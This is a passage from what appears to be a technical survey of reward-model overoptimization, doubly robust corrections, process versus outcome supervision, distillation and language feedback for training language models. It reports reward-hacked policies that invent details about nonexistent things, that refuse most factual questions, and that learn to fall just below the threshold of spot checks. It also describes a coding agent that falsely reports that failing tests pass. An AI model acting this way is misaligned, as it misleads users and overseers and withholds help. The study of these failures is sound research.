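Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. Random noise alone would not explain it. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed noise, unrelated to the true score and with the same variance, each point of predicted gain would bring half a point of real gain, and more optimization would always help. In their experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward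 Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines which reward model errors matter by comparing models that reverse the ranking of either the best or the worst answers. When the best answers are misranked, the win rate collapses as the KL divergence grows, though the errors may look harmless while the divergence is small. A reward model that ranks the best answers correctly is enough to guide training. An average error over typical answers can hide this difference, because the best answers are a small part of the sample.

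Reward optimization improves slowly as preference data is added. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They optimized by selecting or reweighting sampled answers and did not train policies.

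Their explanation resembles the unstructured bandit problem. Suppose the rewards of different outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ outputs and give no information about the rest. The best of $2M$ such draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$, which is roughly the most any learner can expect to gain. Real rewards have more structure, so the close fit is somewhat surprising.

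Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty. At the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold scores levelled off instead of collapsing, which the team attributes to the penalty.

The two reward models had the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, about 80%, but the policies trained against them failed in opposite ways. The team tested each policy on neutral factual questions and on questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist.

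| Reward model used in training | Policy | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen | 10% | 83% |
| None | Llama | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Qwen | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to responses that stated specific details confidently, while the Llama reward model favoured responses that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. A developer could not have predicted from the accuracy figures alone which failure would occur.

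### Correcting the predictions with real scores

A learner can remove the bias by adding a correction whenever it gets a real score. If it samples output $y_t$ from the distribution $p_t$, the *doubly robust* estimate of any output's score is

$$\tilde r_t(y)=\hat r_t(y)+\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y_t]}{p_t(y)}\,\big(r_t(y)-\hat r_t(y)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model predicts 0.6 for an output whose true reward is 0.8, and the learner samples that output with probability 0.01. The estimate that adds the importance-weighted prediction error to the prediction is 0.6 + 0.2/0.01 = 20.6 when the learner samples the output and 0.6 otherwise, which averages to 0.8. Importance weighting without a reward model would give 80 when the learner samples the output and 0 otherwise.

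*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied this technique to contextual bandits. It is called doubly robust because its estimates are accurate if either the reward model or the model of the past policy is good, as Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. The second condition is easy to meet for answers from a known language model, because software can compute the model's sampling probabilities exactly. For preference data, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm that converges to the right answer if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

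The correction must use scores that did not influence the prediction. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) suggests fitting the reward model on a separate dataset. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows that, in online training, fitting the model only on earlier rounds also keeps the estimate unbiased.

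To see what this does to the regret bound, return to the proof for EXP3, where the average squared estimate introduced the factor of $K$. Suppose the learner sets each round's probabilities using the predicted scores as well as past estimates. Only the prediction errors $e_t(y)=r_t(y)-\hat r_t(y)$ then enter that term:

$$\sum_y p_t(y)\cdot\frac{e_t(y)^2}{p_t(y)}=\sum_y e_t(y)^2$$

If this sum is at most $V$ in every round and the reward model never underestimates an output's reward, the rest of the proof bounds the expected regret by $\sqrt{2VT\ln K}$. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (2018) describes similar full-information bounds, which also grow with the square root of the summed squared errors.

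For text, $V$ is usually still enormous. An error of 0.01 on each of $10^{500}$ texts gives $V=10^{496}$. Noise also counts as error, so if every score is a fair coin flip, $V$ averages $K/4$ even when the reward model predicts every average score perfectly. Over all possible texts, the bound is useful only if the predictions are exactly right on almost every one.

The correction helps much more when the learner chooses from a short list. Suppose the list has 16 answers to one repeated prompt, and no score is ever more than 0.1 from its prediction. Raising every prediction by 0.1 ensures that none is below the actual score and no error exceeds 0.2. Then $V\le0.64$, and average regret falls below 0.05 after about 1,400 rounds, compared with 35,000 for EXP3 without predictions.

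Underestimates need this special treatment because a learner rarely samples an output with a low predicted score, so it rarely gets the real score that would correct the prediction. *Taking a hint* (2020) identifies this as the hard case for bandits with predicted losses. Uniform sampling would find such outputs, but the added regret grows with $K$.

The correction also works well for evaluating a new policy on answers from a similar old one. Each answer's correction is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If this ratio averages 4 over the new policy's answers, the reward model's errors are about 0.1 regardless of the ratio, and there are 10,000 scored answers, the correction adds a standard error of about 0.002. Importance weighting alone has a standard error of about 0.014 if every score is 0.8. Without the correction, the reward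 model's estimate could be off by 0.2 no matter how many answers the developer collects. But for long texts, the average ratio can be very large.

Overseers don't have to score every sampled answer. If they score a random 2%, a trainer can use the reward model's prediction for every answer and add 50 times the prediction error for those they check. This estimate is correct on average for every sampled answer, but a prediction error of 0.1 produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. Wang, Du and colleagues tested random checks that replaced the proxy score with the gold score and also penalized large overestimates. With the expected penalty held fixed, raising the share of checked answers from 2% to 20% improved the win rate by about 4 points. Rare checks with severe penalties barely beat no checks. When the checks targeted suspicious answers, slightly more training samples than expected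 fell just below the threshold for a check, an early sign that policies may learn to avoid predictable checks.

### Refitting on fresh outputs

Developers can also retrain the reward model on answers from the current policy. The new data come from almost the same distribution as the learner's next answers, so the density ratio for those answers is close to 1, and the overestimate on them shrinks to about $\varepsilon$. The underestimate on the comparator's outputs does not shrink in the same way. For the coding agent that almost never admits failure, a developer could add admissions to the data by hand. The reward model might then score other admissions correctly, but the policy would still have to write one before reinforcement learning could reward it.

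Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of refitting. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is $b\,d\ln k$ higher than with a single stage. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so each additional refit adds less. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and that distances add up, and did not test the prediction. Refitting does not change the loss from ordinary noise, which affects $a$.

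Later evidence also indicates that retraining the reward model is only a temporary repair. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but with diminishing gains. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update restored a proxy's agreement with an expert model's scores. But when the proxy learned only from numerical scores, the policy overoptimized it again within 200 training steps every time. A regret argument therefore has to include the harm done between updates.

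An imperfect reward model can still help early in online training. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the learner several existing reward models without saying which is best. The learner derives a policy from each model and estimates the policies' values from new human preferences. With $W$ reward models, the regret from following these policies is at first of order $\sqrt{Wt}+\Delta t$ after $t$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is how far the best of them falls short of the optimal value of the KL-regularized objective. The second term grows linearly because following these policies does not correct that shortfall. To limit it, the learner also trains a policy on its own data and switches once that policy looks better. Regret eventually grows only like $\sqrt T$, without a factor for the complexity of the policy class, but the time this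 takes depends on a factor of about $e^{2/\beta}$, as in the bound for greedy sampling.

A simpler version was tested on news summaries with an 80-million-parameter model and simulated human preferences. After three rounds, it won 54.0% of comparisons against training without the extra reward models and 50.6% against a version that always followed the best of those models. By the third round, it had mostly gone back to ordinary online training.

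Neither refitting nor a doubly robust correction can fix errors in the overseer's scores. Gao and colleagues point to a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More scores from the same people would have confirmed the mistake. The experiments with gold reward models do not capture this problem because they treat the gold score as the truth.

### Programs that check answers

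A proof checker or a test suite can score any output without a human, and its error can be much smaller than that of a learned reward model. If the check is exactly right, then $\varepsilon=0$, both estimation errors disappear, and drawing more answers can only help. Search remains a problem, because a correct proof can be rewarded only if the model samples it.

Even a small error rate in a check can matter when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in 10,000 attempts and a wrong program that passes all the tests once in 1,000. The tests give the wrong result on only 0.1% of attempts, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.03, but 91% of the programs that pass are wrong. Sampling until a program passes doesn't change this percentage, and reinforcement learning against these tests rewards wrong programs ten times as often as correct ones.

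Some evidence suggests that training with such checks avoids one bias of learned reward models. In their study of rent-seeking, Wang and colleagues also examined checkpoints from three series of open models. Heavy formatting became more common by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers optimized for preferences, then stayed level during a final stage that included rewards from automatic checks. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the models had learned to exploit gaps in the checks.

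## Scores for each step: combinatorial and semi-bandit feedback

A proof checker can identify the line that fails, and a test suite can report each test separately, so a learner can get several scores for each output instead of one. Online learning theory studies this situation in *combinatorial* problems, where an action consists of $m$ components chosen from $n$ and its loss is the sum of the components' losses.

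Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012), in *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, give the example of sending data through a network. An action is a route, and its components are the links along it. Under full information, the learner sees the delay on every link in the network. Under *semi-bandit feedback*, it sees the delay on each link of the route it chose. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the route's total delay.

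To apply this to text, suppose for now that a token's loss depends only on the token and its position. With 100 positions and 100,000 possible tokens, $m=100$ and $n=10^7$, though there are still $10^{500}$ possible outputs. Each token's loss lies between 0 and 1, so regret can reach 100 per round. The table ignores constants and, except in the first row, logarithms.

| Feedback | Best achievable regret | Rounds until average regret is a tenth of the maximum |
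|---|---|---|
| Full information | $m\sqrt{T\ln(n/m)}$ | 1,200 |
| Score for each chosen token | $\sqrt{mnT}$ | 10 million |
| Total only | $m^{3/2}\sqrt{nT}$ | 100 billion |
| Total only, without assuming that losses add up | $m\sqrt{KT}$ | $10^{502}$ |

Most of the improvement comes from assuming that losses are additive, which removes $K$ even when the learner sees only totals. Token scores reduce the number of rounds by another factor of $m^2$, or 10,000.

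### Why component scores help

With component scores, the learner only has to keep a probability $x_i$ for each component, which here means ten million numbers. When it samples component $i$, it estimates the loss as $\ell_i/x_i$, and otherwise as 0. The troublesome term in the proof for EXP3, the average squared estimate, becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\cdot\frac{\ell_i^2}{x_i}=\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i^2\;\le\;n$$

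so $n$ takes the place of $K$. There are $10^{495}$ texts with "the" in third position, and sampling any of them gives the learner a score for that choice. In this example, the learner is simply running 100 separate bandits with 100,000 arms each. Audibert and colleagues prove that regret of at most $2\sqrt{2mnT}$ is also possible when the choices constrain each other, as the links of a route do.

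Totals are less informative because they add up the noise as well as the losses. Suppose a grader's mood shifts every token's loss by the same random amount each round, typically 0.1. The total over 100 tokens then shifts by 10, but replacing one token with a better one changes the total only by that token's advantage. Detecting the advantage takes $100^2$ times as many samples as it would with token scores. *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2017) uses shared noise of this kind to prove that the factor $m^{3/2}$ is unavoidable. Audibert and colleagues had conjectured a factor of $m$, which would have reduced the 100 billion rounds to one billion.

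### A token's worth depends on the tokens before it

"Canberra" is correct after "The capital of Australia is" but wrong after "The largest city in Australia is". A score for a token is therefore a score for that token together with everything before it, so the components are prefixes. There are about $n=10^{500}$ prefixes of up to 100 tokens, which makes the semi-bandit bound vacuous for the first $10^{498}$ rounds.

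Whether step scores still help depends on what they measure. Suppose the only good output is a secret 100-token password. If each step's score is the reward earned at that step, the first 99 tokens always score 0, and the learner is no better off than with a single score for the whole output. But if the score shows whether the text so far matches the password, the learner can find the password one token at a time, in about 50,000 attempts per position on average, or five million in total.

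The checks also have to be frequent. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines *k-step supervision*, in which the learner gets a label only every $k$ steps. With $k=5$, each five-step stretch of the password has $10^{25}$ possibilities, and the search takes about $10^{26}$ attempts.

A reference model can shorten the search further. If it gives each correct token a probability of ½, it generates the whole password about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, but with a check after every token, about two attempts per position are enough. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a similar result. With process rewards, which score each step, policy-gradient training needs a base model that predicts the next token well, but not necessarily one that predicts complete answers well.

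A regret bound for text requires the learner to apply what it discovers about one prefix to others. It can do this if many prefixes lead to the same situation. For example, two partial proofs that leave the same goal to prove can continue in the same way. Suppose an answer has 100 steps, with 1,000 situations at each step and 50 options in each. Then $n=5$ million, and average regret falls to a tenth of the maximum after about five million rounds. The learner has to know which prefixes count as the same situation and where each option leads.

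*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reduces the situations to two, in which the reasoning so far is either valid or broken. A valid chain breaks at step $t$ with probability $\alpha_t$, and a broken one recovers with probability $\beta_t$, so the probability of being valid is

$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If the chain was valid with probability 0.9, breaks with probability 0.2 and recovers with probability 0.5, the new probability that it is valid is 0.77. This update is useful for training a reward model on partial labels, but it still depends on the prefix because the model has to predict $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the text.

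Step scores may instead come from a small class of functions. If each step's score is linear in a frozen 4,096-dimensional embedding of the prefix, the determinant argument for linear rewards applies to 100 embeddings per text and gives regret of order $d\sqrt{mT}$. This bound falls to a tenth of the maximum regret after about 17 million rounds, or about 1.7 billion if the learner sees only totals. Neither figure depends on the number of prefixes. *Optimal Arm Elimination Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (2025) proves that regret of order $\sqrt{dmT}$ is unavoidable for linear component scores, so it may be possible to improve the $d\sqrt{mT}$ bound.

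### Process and outcome supervision

Research on mathematical reasoning calls step scores *process supervision* and a single score for the complete answer *outcome supervision*. Process supervision is expensive because someone has to judge every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that step scores may give the learner little extra information.

They study *offline* learning, where the learner has a fixed collection of answers written by a reference policy. Their method fits step rewards by regression so that the sum for each answer matches its total score, then uses the fitted rewards as if they were real step scores. With $m$ steps per answer, $N$ candidate reward functions and $M$ scored answers, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of order

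$$m^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln N}{M}}$$

Here $C$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and choices, between how often the policy makes that choice in that situation and how often the reference policy does.

The regression can estimate a policy's total score accurately even if it credits the wrong steps, for example by overrating an early step by 0.3 and underrating a later one by the same amount. Suppose two arguments lead to the same lemma and two continuations start from it. If the fitted total is nearly right for all four combinations, the errors on the two arguments must be nearly equal, and so must the errors on the two continuations. The argument errors then nearly cancel the continuation errors, so the fitted total is also nearly right for a policy that combines them in different proportions.

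The reference policy therefore has to cover only individual steps, not whole sequences. In the earlier example, where the policy makes each of 100 choices twice as likely, $C$ can be as low as 2 instead of $10^{30}$.

With text, however, only one route leads to each prefix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when actions are tokens, $C$ essentially becomes the coverage coefficient of the complete text, which is $10^{30}$ in this example. Their theorem then adds nothing to the Cauchy-Schwarz bound for reward models. Standard guarantees for process supervision contain the same coefficient, so the guarantees for the two kinds of feedback are similar and both are too weak to be useful.

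The result also assumes that the final score is a sum. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that for sums, outcome supervision adds exactly one factor of the number of steps, $m$. But if an answer counts only when every step succeeds, the number of samples needed can grow like $2^m$. If each of 20 steps is independently right in half the logged answers, about one answer in a million passes, and the failures do not show which step went wrong. Mathematical proofs are closer to this case than to a sum.

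### When only the step scores contain the clue

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found an exponential gap even for sums, in a problem with only two steps. The learner picks a direction in a $d$-dimensional space, and one secret direction is best. Let $s$ be the similarity between the two, measured by their inner product. No two available directions have a similarity above ⅔. The average scores are

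$$r_1=\tfrac13\big(1+s+\max\{0,\,s-\tfrac23\}\big),\qquad r_2=\tfrac13(1-s)$$

| Similarity to the secret direction | First step's score | Second step's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

When the two step scores are added, their linear parts cancel, leaving a single neuron whose hidden direction acts as a password. With $d=4{,}096$, a learner that sees only totals has to search through about $10^{360}$ possible directions. A learner that sees the step scores can tell whether it is getting closer, and the second score is linear, so about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best total. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is about 7 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

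This is consistent with the offline result because the two theorems measure difficulty differently. Jia and colleagues' bound depends on coverage, and no sampling distribution can cover $10^{360}$ directions well, so their bound would be enormous here too. If the reference policy already picked the secret direction 1% of the time, totals would be enough to identify it. Step scores make an exponential difference when coverage is poor and the learner has to rely on the structure of the rewards to find a good output. This difference disappears when step scores are exactly linear, because their sum is also linear, whereas the sum of two nonlinear functions that are each easy to learn can be hard to learn.

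Chen and colleagues also prove that online learning from totals alone is possible when coverability is low. For problems like text, where each choice has a known result, their simpler algorithm needs only a class of value functions that contains the true one. A *value function* gives the best total reward still obtainable from a given prefix. With ten steps, a coverability of 64 and a value function with 4,096 16-bit weights, their bound on average regret falls below 0.05 after about $10^{13}$ rounds, ignoring constants and a factor of $\ln T$. The bound contains the fourth power of the number of steps, so it rises steeply as steps are added.

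The learner can't safely fit step rewards first and explore afterwards. In a small example from the paper, the first step actually earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for option A or 0.19 for option B. A rival reward function gives the first step 0, A 0.38 and B 0.39. Both functions predict a total of 0.39 for B, so a learner that has tried only B can't tell them apart. If it adopts the rival function, it will keep choosing B and lose 0.01 in every round. The paper's algorithm chooses rewards and values together and favours optimistic combinations, so it would try A, for which the true function predicts a total of 0.40.

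### Making step scores from outcomes

A developer without human step labels can have a model complete the answer several times from each step and use the share of completions that succeed as that step's estimated value. With 20 steps and 16 completions from each, this takes 320 extra completions per answer, and each estimate has a standard error of up to 0.125.

Using these values directly as rewards can favour the wrong answer. Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time after opening A, but the best next step raises this to 100%. It succeeds 80% of the time after opening B, and no next step improves on that. The values add up to $0.4+1.0=1.4$ for A and $0.8+0.8=1.6$ for B, so training would favour B. The developer should instead reward the *change* in value at each step, known as the advantage. The changes add up to 1.0 minus the starting value for A and 0.8 minus the same starting value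 for B, so training would favour A.

Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage under any policy preserves the best answer, whereas rewarding it by its value can lose at least a third of the maximum reward. Researchers have used both in practice.

Training on outcomes alone may also teach a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a verifier trained only to predict whether an answer is right must encode information about which steps are right, provided its predictions are accurate and the steps largely determine the outcome. The guarantee fails when the verifier can predict the outcome from superficial features of the answer, or when wrong reasoning often leads to a right answer.

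### Experiments with step labels

The best-known evidence for process supervision comes from Hunter Lightman and others. In 2023, they had people check each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems and trained a verifier on the labels. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that this improved performance by about 8% compared with a verifier trained on final answers, and estimates that the same gain from pretraining would have taken about eight times as much computation. Training the verifier took only about 0.001% of the pretraining computation, so the main cost was human labour.

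Whether it is worth labelling every step depends on what each label costs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, gives the example of a compliance assistant that reaches a verdict in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Process supervision needs 12 labels per example, while outcome supervision needs only one, for the final verdict. If all labels cost the same, process supervision saves money only when it cuts the number of examples needed by more than a factor of 12. If a program can check the final answer for free, process supervision can't save money on labels.

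Step scores can also make reinforcement learning unstable when they replace the outcome score. *PRPO* (2026) hypothesizes that such training collapses early because the penalty for a bad early step makes the whole prefix less likely, and with it any good step that follows. It proposes combining the step scores with the outcome score.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a controlled study of logical reasoning, found that rewarding both the reasoning and the final answer worked better than rewarding the final answer alone. When the reward depended only on the final answer, reinforcement learning made models worse at abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of some observations. Giving a weight of 0.2 to agreement with a correct chain of reasoning was enough to reverse the decline. The tasks were artificial, so a correct chain was available for every problem, which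 is rarely the case in real deployments.

### A teacher that scores every next token

*On-policy distillation* provides far more feedback per answer. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model reads it and gives the probability of every possible next token at each position. The student learns to match these probabilities. The KL divergence between the two models over complete texts breaks down exactly into a sum over positions:

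$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{T}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\sum_{i=1}^m D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm T}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm T}$ is the teacher and $y_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$. Suppose the student has written "The tests" and gives "passed", "failed" and "ran" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. One pass of the teacher shows that "failed" should be more likely, even if the student wrote "passed". The student gets full information about the next token at every prefix it visits, or ten million scores for a 100-token text, but none about prefixes it does not visit.

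The password problem shows how much this can help when the teacher knows the password.

| Feedback on each attempt | Failed attempts before the learner finds a 100-token password |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the complete text | $5\times10^{499}$ on average |
| Whether each prefix is still correct | 5 million on average |
| The teacher's probabilities for every next token | at most 100 |

Such a teacher could also write the password once for the student to copy. But scoring the student's own text teaches the student what to do after its own mistakes. A student trained only on the teacher's texts never sees the prefixes that result from those mistakes. According to *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), researchers have had teachers score student-written prefixes since 2020.

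Storing all the scores takes a lot of memory. *SWE-OPD* (2026) applies the method to coding agents, whose histories can exceed 128,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, scoring every token at 128,000 positions would produce 12.8 billion numbers, or about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. *SWE-OPD* therefore keeps the teacher's scores only for the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) keeps 16 scores per position, which would take about 4 megabytes for the same history. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most common version scores only the token the student wrote, which takes even less memory.

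Scoring fewer tokens brings back part of the problem with rare outputs. The coding agent from earlier admits failure only one time in a million, but it regularly reaches the point where it has to write "passed" or "failed", so an honest teacher that scores the whole vocabulary can correct it immediately. A teacher that scores only the 16 likeliest tokens may miss "failed". If the teacher scores only the sampled token, the agent learns that "passed" is a poor choice but gets no direct evidence about "failed" until it writes that token.

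Matching the teacher at each position can also be short-sighted, because it ignores how a token affects which prefixes come later. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which minimizes the divergence separately at every prefix the student visits, from minimizing the divergence over complete texts, which is a reinforcement learning problem. *Beyond Token Alignment* also cites a 2026 finding that distillation works better when teacher and student have compatible reasoning patterns.

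Developers already use the method in products. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) cites KAT-Coder-V2, a coding model that combines five specialized experts. Developers first have to train the experts, and any exploration needed to find good answers has to happen during that training. The student's comparator is the teacher, so a student that matches the teacher perfectly also repeats its mistakes. The overseer's scores affect the student only through the teacher's training.

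## Critiques and corrections in natural language

A teacher model can score every possible next token, but a human reviewer can't and usually responds in words or by rewriting the answer. Suppose a coding agent reports that a program passes its tests when it fails one. A reviewer could say what kind of request the report would suit, point out which sentence is false, change "passes" to "fails", or write the ideal report from scratch. These responses give the learner progressively more information about the best output, and the dependence of regret on $K$ changes accordingly.

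### Describing what the output did

Descriptions require the least from the teacher. Someone who can't program a household robot can still watch it walk to the sofa and say "go to the sofa". That description is a *hindsight instruction*, a request that the output would have satisfied. In the setting Misra and colleagues analysed in 2024, the learner responds to a request, and the teacher then draws a hindsight instruction at random from those that fit the response. The learner never sees its reward, which is the probability that the teacher would have described the response with the original request.

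Their lower bound hides one good output, much as Auer and colleagues did for scores. Two requests, A and B, arrive equally often, and there are $K$ possible responses. For nearly all of them, the teacher says "A" or "B" with equal probability. For one secret response, the probability of "A" is $\tfrac12+\sqrt{K/T}$, which makes that response the best answer to request A. Any other response is best for B. A description therefore carries no more information than a pass-or-fail score, and it concerns only the response that the learner gave. For every algorithm, regret on at least one of these problems is at least

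$$\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{8}$$

with probability at least $1/(4e)$, or about 9%. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so this construction needs $T\ge4K$. For shorter runs, one can fix the secret response's advantage at ¼. A learner that never finds it then loses ¼ on each request for A, or 0.125 per round on average.

To remove $K$, Misra and colleagues assume that the teacher's probabilities have *low rank*:

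$$P(x\mid y)=f^\star(x)\cdot g^\star(y)$$

Here $g^\star$ is a known embedding of the response in $d$ dimensions, and $f^\star$ assigns an unknown vector to each request, so one description gives information about every response with a similar embedding. The algorithm, LORIL, fits $f$ by maximum likelihood, adds a bonus for rare directions, as OFUL does, and picks the response with the highest optimistic probability. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\ln|\mathcal F|}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates for $f$. With $d=4{,}096$ and a million 16-bit weights in $f$, average regret falls below 0.05 after about 18 trillion rounds, ignoring constants.

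For ordinary language, this figure is too optimistic because of how the setting defines reward. A teacher can phrase the same request in many ways. If it spreads its descriptions evenly over a million phrasings, even a perfect response gets a reward of only one millionth, so no response can have more regret than that. The bound then stays vacuous for about $4.5\times10^{22}$ rounds. Grouping all phrasings of a request together would avoid the problem, but the learner would have to know which phrasings mean the same thing.

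On a synthetic problem that satisfied the low-rank assumption, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method. On a task of picking the image that matches an instruction, where the assumption failed, it had 4.8% less. Neither task was designed to make exploration hard. LORIL also has to search all $K$ responses for the best one. A proposed workaround when $K$ is exponentially large is to sample a shortlist and search only that.

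Some training methods for language models relabel outputs in a similar way. A *feedback-conditioned policy* learns which answers lead to which feedback, and at deployment the developer asks it for an answer that leads to praise. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that such methods don't use the feedback to identify which part of a failed answer was at fault. They also have no examples of the desired kind until an answer earns praise.

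### Naming the fault

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives feedback in words but no score. The learner considers a set of *hypotheses*, each a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward $r_h(y)$ of every output $y$ and the feedback that output would receive. A *hypothesis verifier* compares a hypothesis $h$ with the feedback $o$ on an output $y$. Its loss $\ell(y,o,h)$ is 0 if the hypothesis and feedback are consistent and positive, up to 1, if they conflict.

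For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner guesses heads. The feedback "match" rules out only 0. A bare "miss" would not rule out 0.5, but "miss, and the coin favours tails" would let a good verifier do so.

The ordinary eluder dimension counts how often a reward can surprise a learner who knows the earlier rewards. The *transfer eluder dimension* replaces knowledge of earlier rewards with knowledge of earlier feedback. It is the length of the longest list of outputs in which, for each $y_i$, there are two hypotheses $h$ and $h'$ with

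$$\sum_{j<i}\Big(\mathbb E_{o\sim h'}[\ell(y_j,o,h)]-\min_{h''}\mathbb E_{o\sim h'}[\ell(y_j,o,h'')]\Big)\le\varepsilon^2,\qquad |r_h(y_i)-r_{h'}(y_i)|>\varepsilon$$

where $o\sim h'$ means that the feedback is what $h'$ would produce. The first condition says that $h$ fits the feedback on all earlier outputs almost as well as any hypothesis could. The second says that $h$ and $h'$ still disagree about the next output's reward. As with the ordinary version, the definition takes the largest length over all error scales of at least $\varepsilon$.

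If the verifier can detect every difference in reward from the feedback, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary one, after rescaling the verifier's loss, and can be exponentially smaller. Suppose an output consists of 1,661 yes-or-no choices, giving about $10^{500}$ possibilities, and only one combination earns a reward. A learner that sees only scores has to search for that combination. If a critic marks each choice as right or wrong, the learner can correct all the wrong ones after a single attempt, and the transfer eluder dimension is 1.

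Xu and colleagues also work out the dimension for a chain of reasoning steps under four kinds of feedback. The table applies their formulas to a secret text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000. The last column uses the regret bound for their algorithm, HELiX, without constants or logarithms of $T$.

| Feedback on each attempt | Transfer eluder dimension, at most about | Failed attempts of a simple learner | Rounds until HELiX's bound on average regret is below 0.05 |
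|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole text is right | $10^{500}$ | $5\times10^{499}$ on average | $2\times10^{1008}$ |
| Position of the first wrong token | 10 million | 5 million on average | $2\times10^{22}$ |
| The right token at that position | 100 | at most 100 | $2\times10^{12}$ |
| The whole correct text | 1 | at most 1 | 180 million |

Pointing out the first mistake helps the learner exactly as much as checking every prefix, because either way the learner finds out where the mistake is but not how to fix it.

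HELiX keeps every hypothesis whose total verifier loss is close to the lowest. If one output is best under all of them, it writes that output. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and writes the best output under that hypothesis. With $N$ hypotheses and transfer eluder dimension $d_{\mathrm{TE}}$, its regret is at most of order

$$T^{3/4}(\ln N)^{1/4}\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{TE}}}$$

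up to logarithms of $T$. The bound is much weaker than the simple learner's performance because it allows noisy feedback and assumes almost nothing about the verifier's loss. When the reward is a known function of the feedback and the verifier uses squared error, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T\,d_{\mathrm{TE}}\ln N}$. The dimension can also be far too pessimistic. If feedback states the best output but says nothing about the rewards of the others, $d_{\mathrm{TE}}$ can be infinite, although HELiX solves the problem after one round.

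The experiments tested HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing up to 20 moves per game. The model proposed three hypotheses with a move for each, then scored every move under every hypothesis. HELiX chose a move that scored highest under all three hypotheses, if there was one, and otherwise the move with the highest single score. It earned more reward than a prompt that asked for one line of reasoning and one move, but it used about four times as many tokens, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. Both games have a small grid of moves, and a program supplies the feedback, so the experiments don't test learning from a human critic in a vast output space.

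### Improving the output

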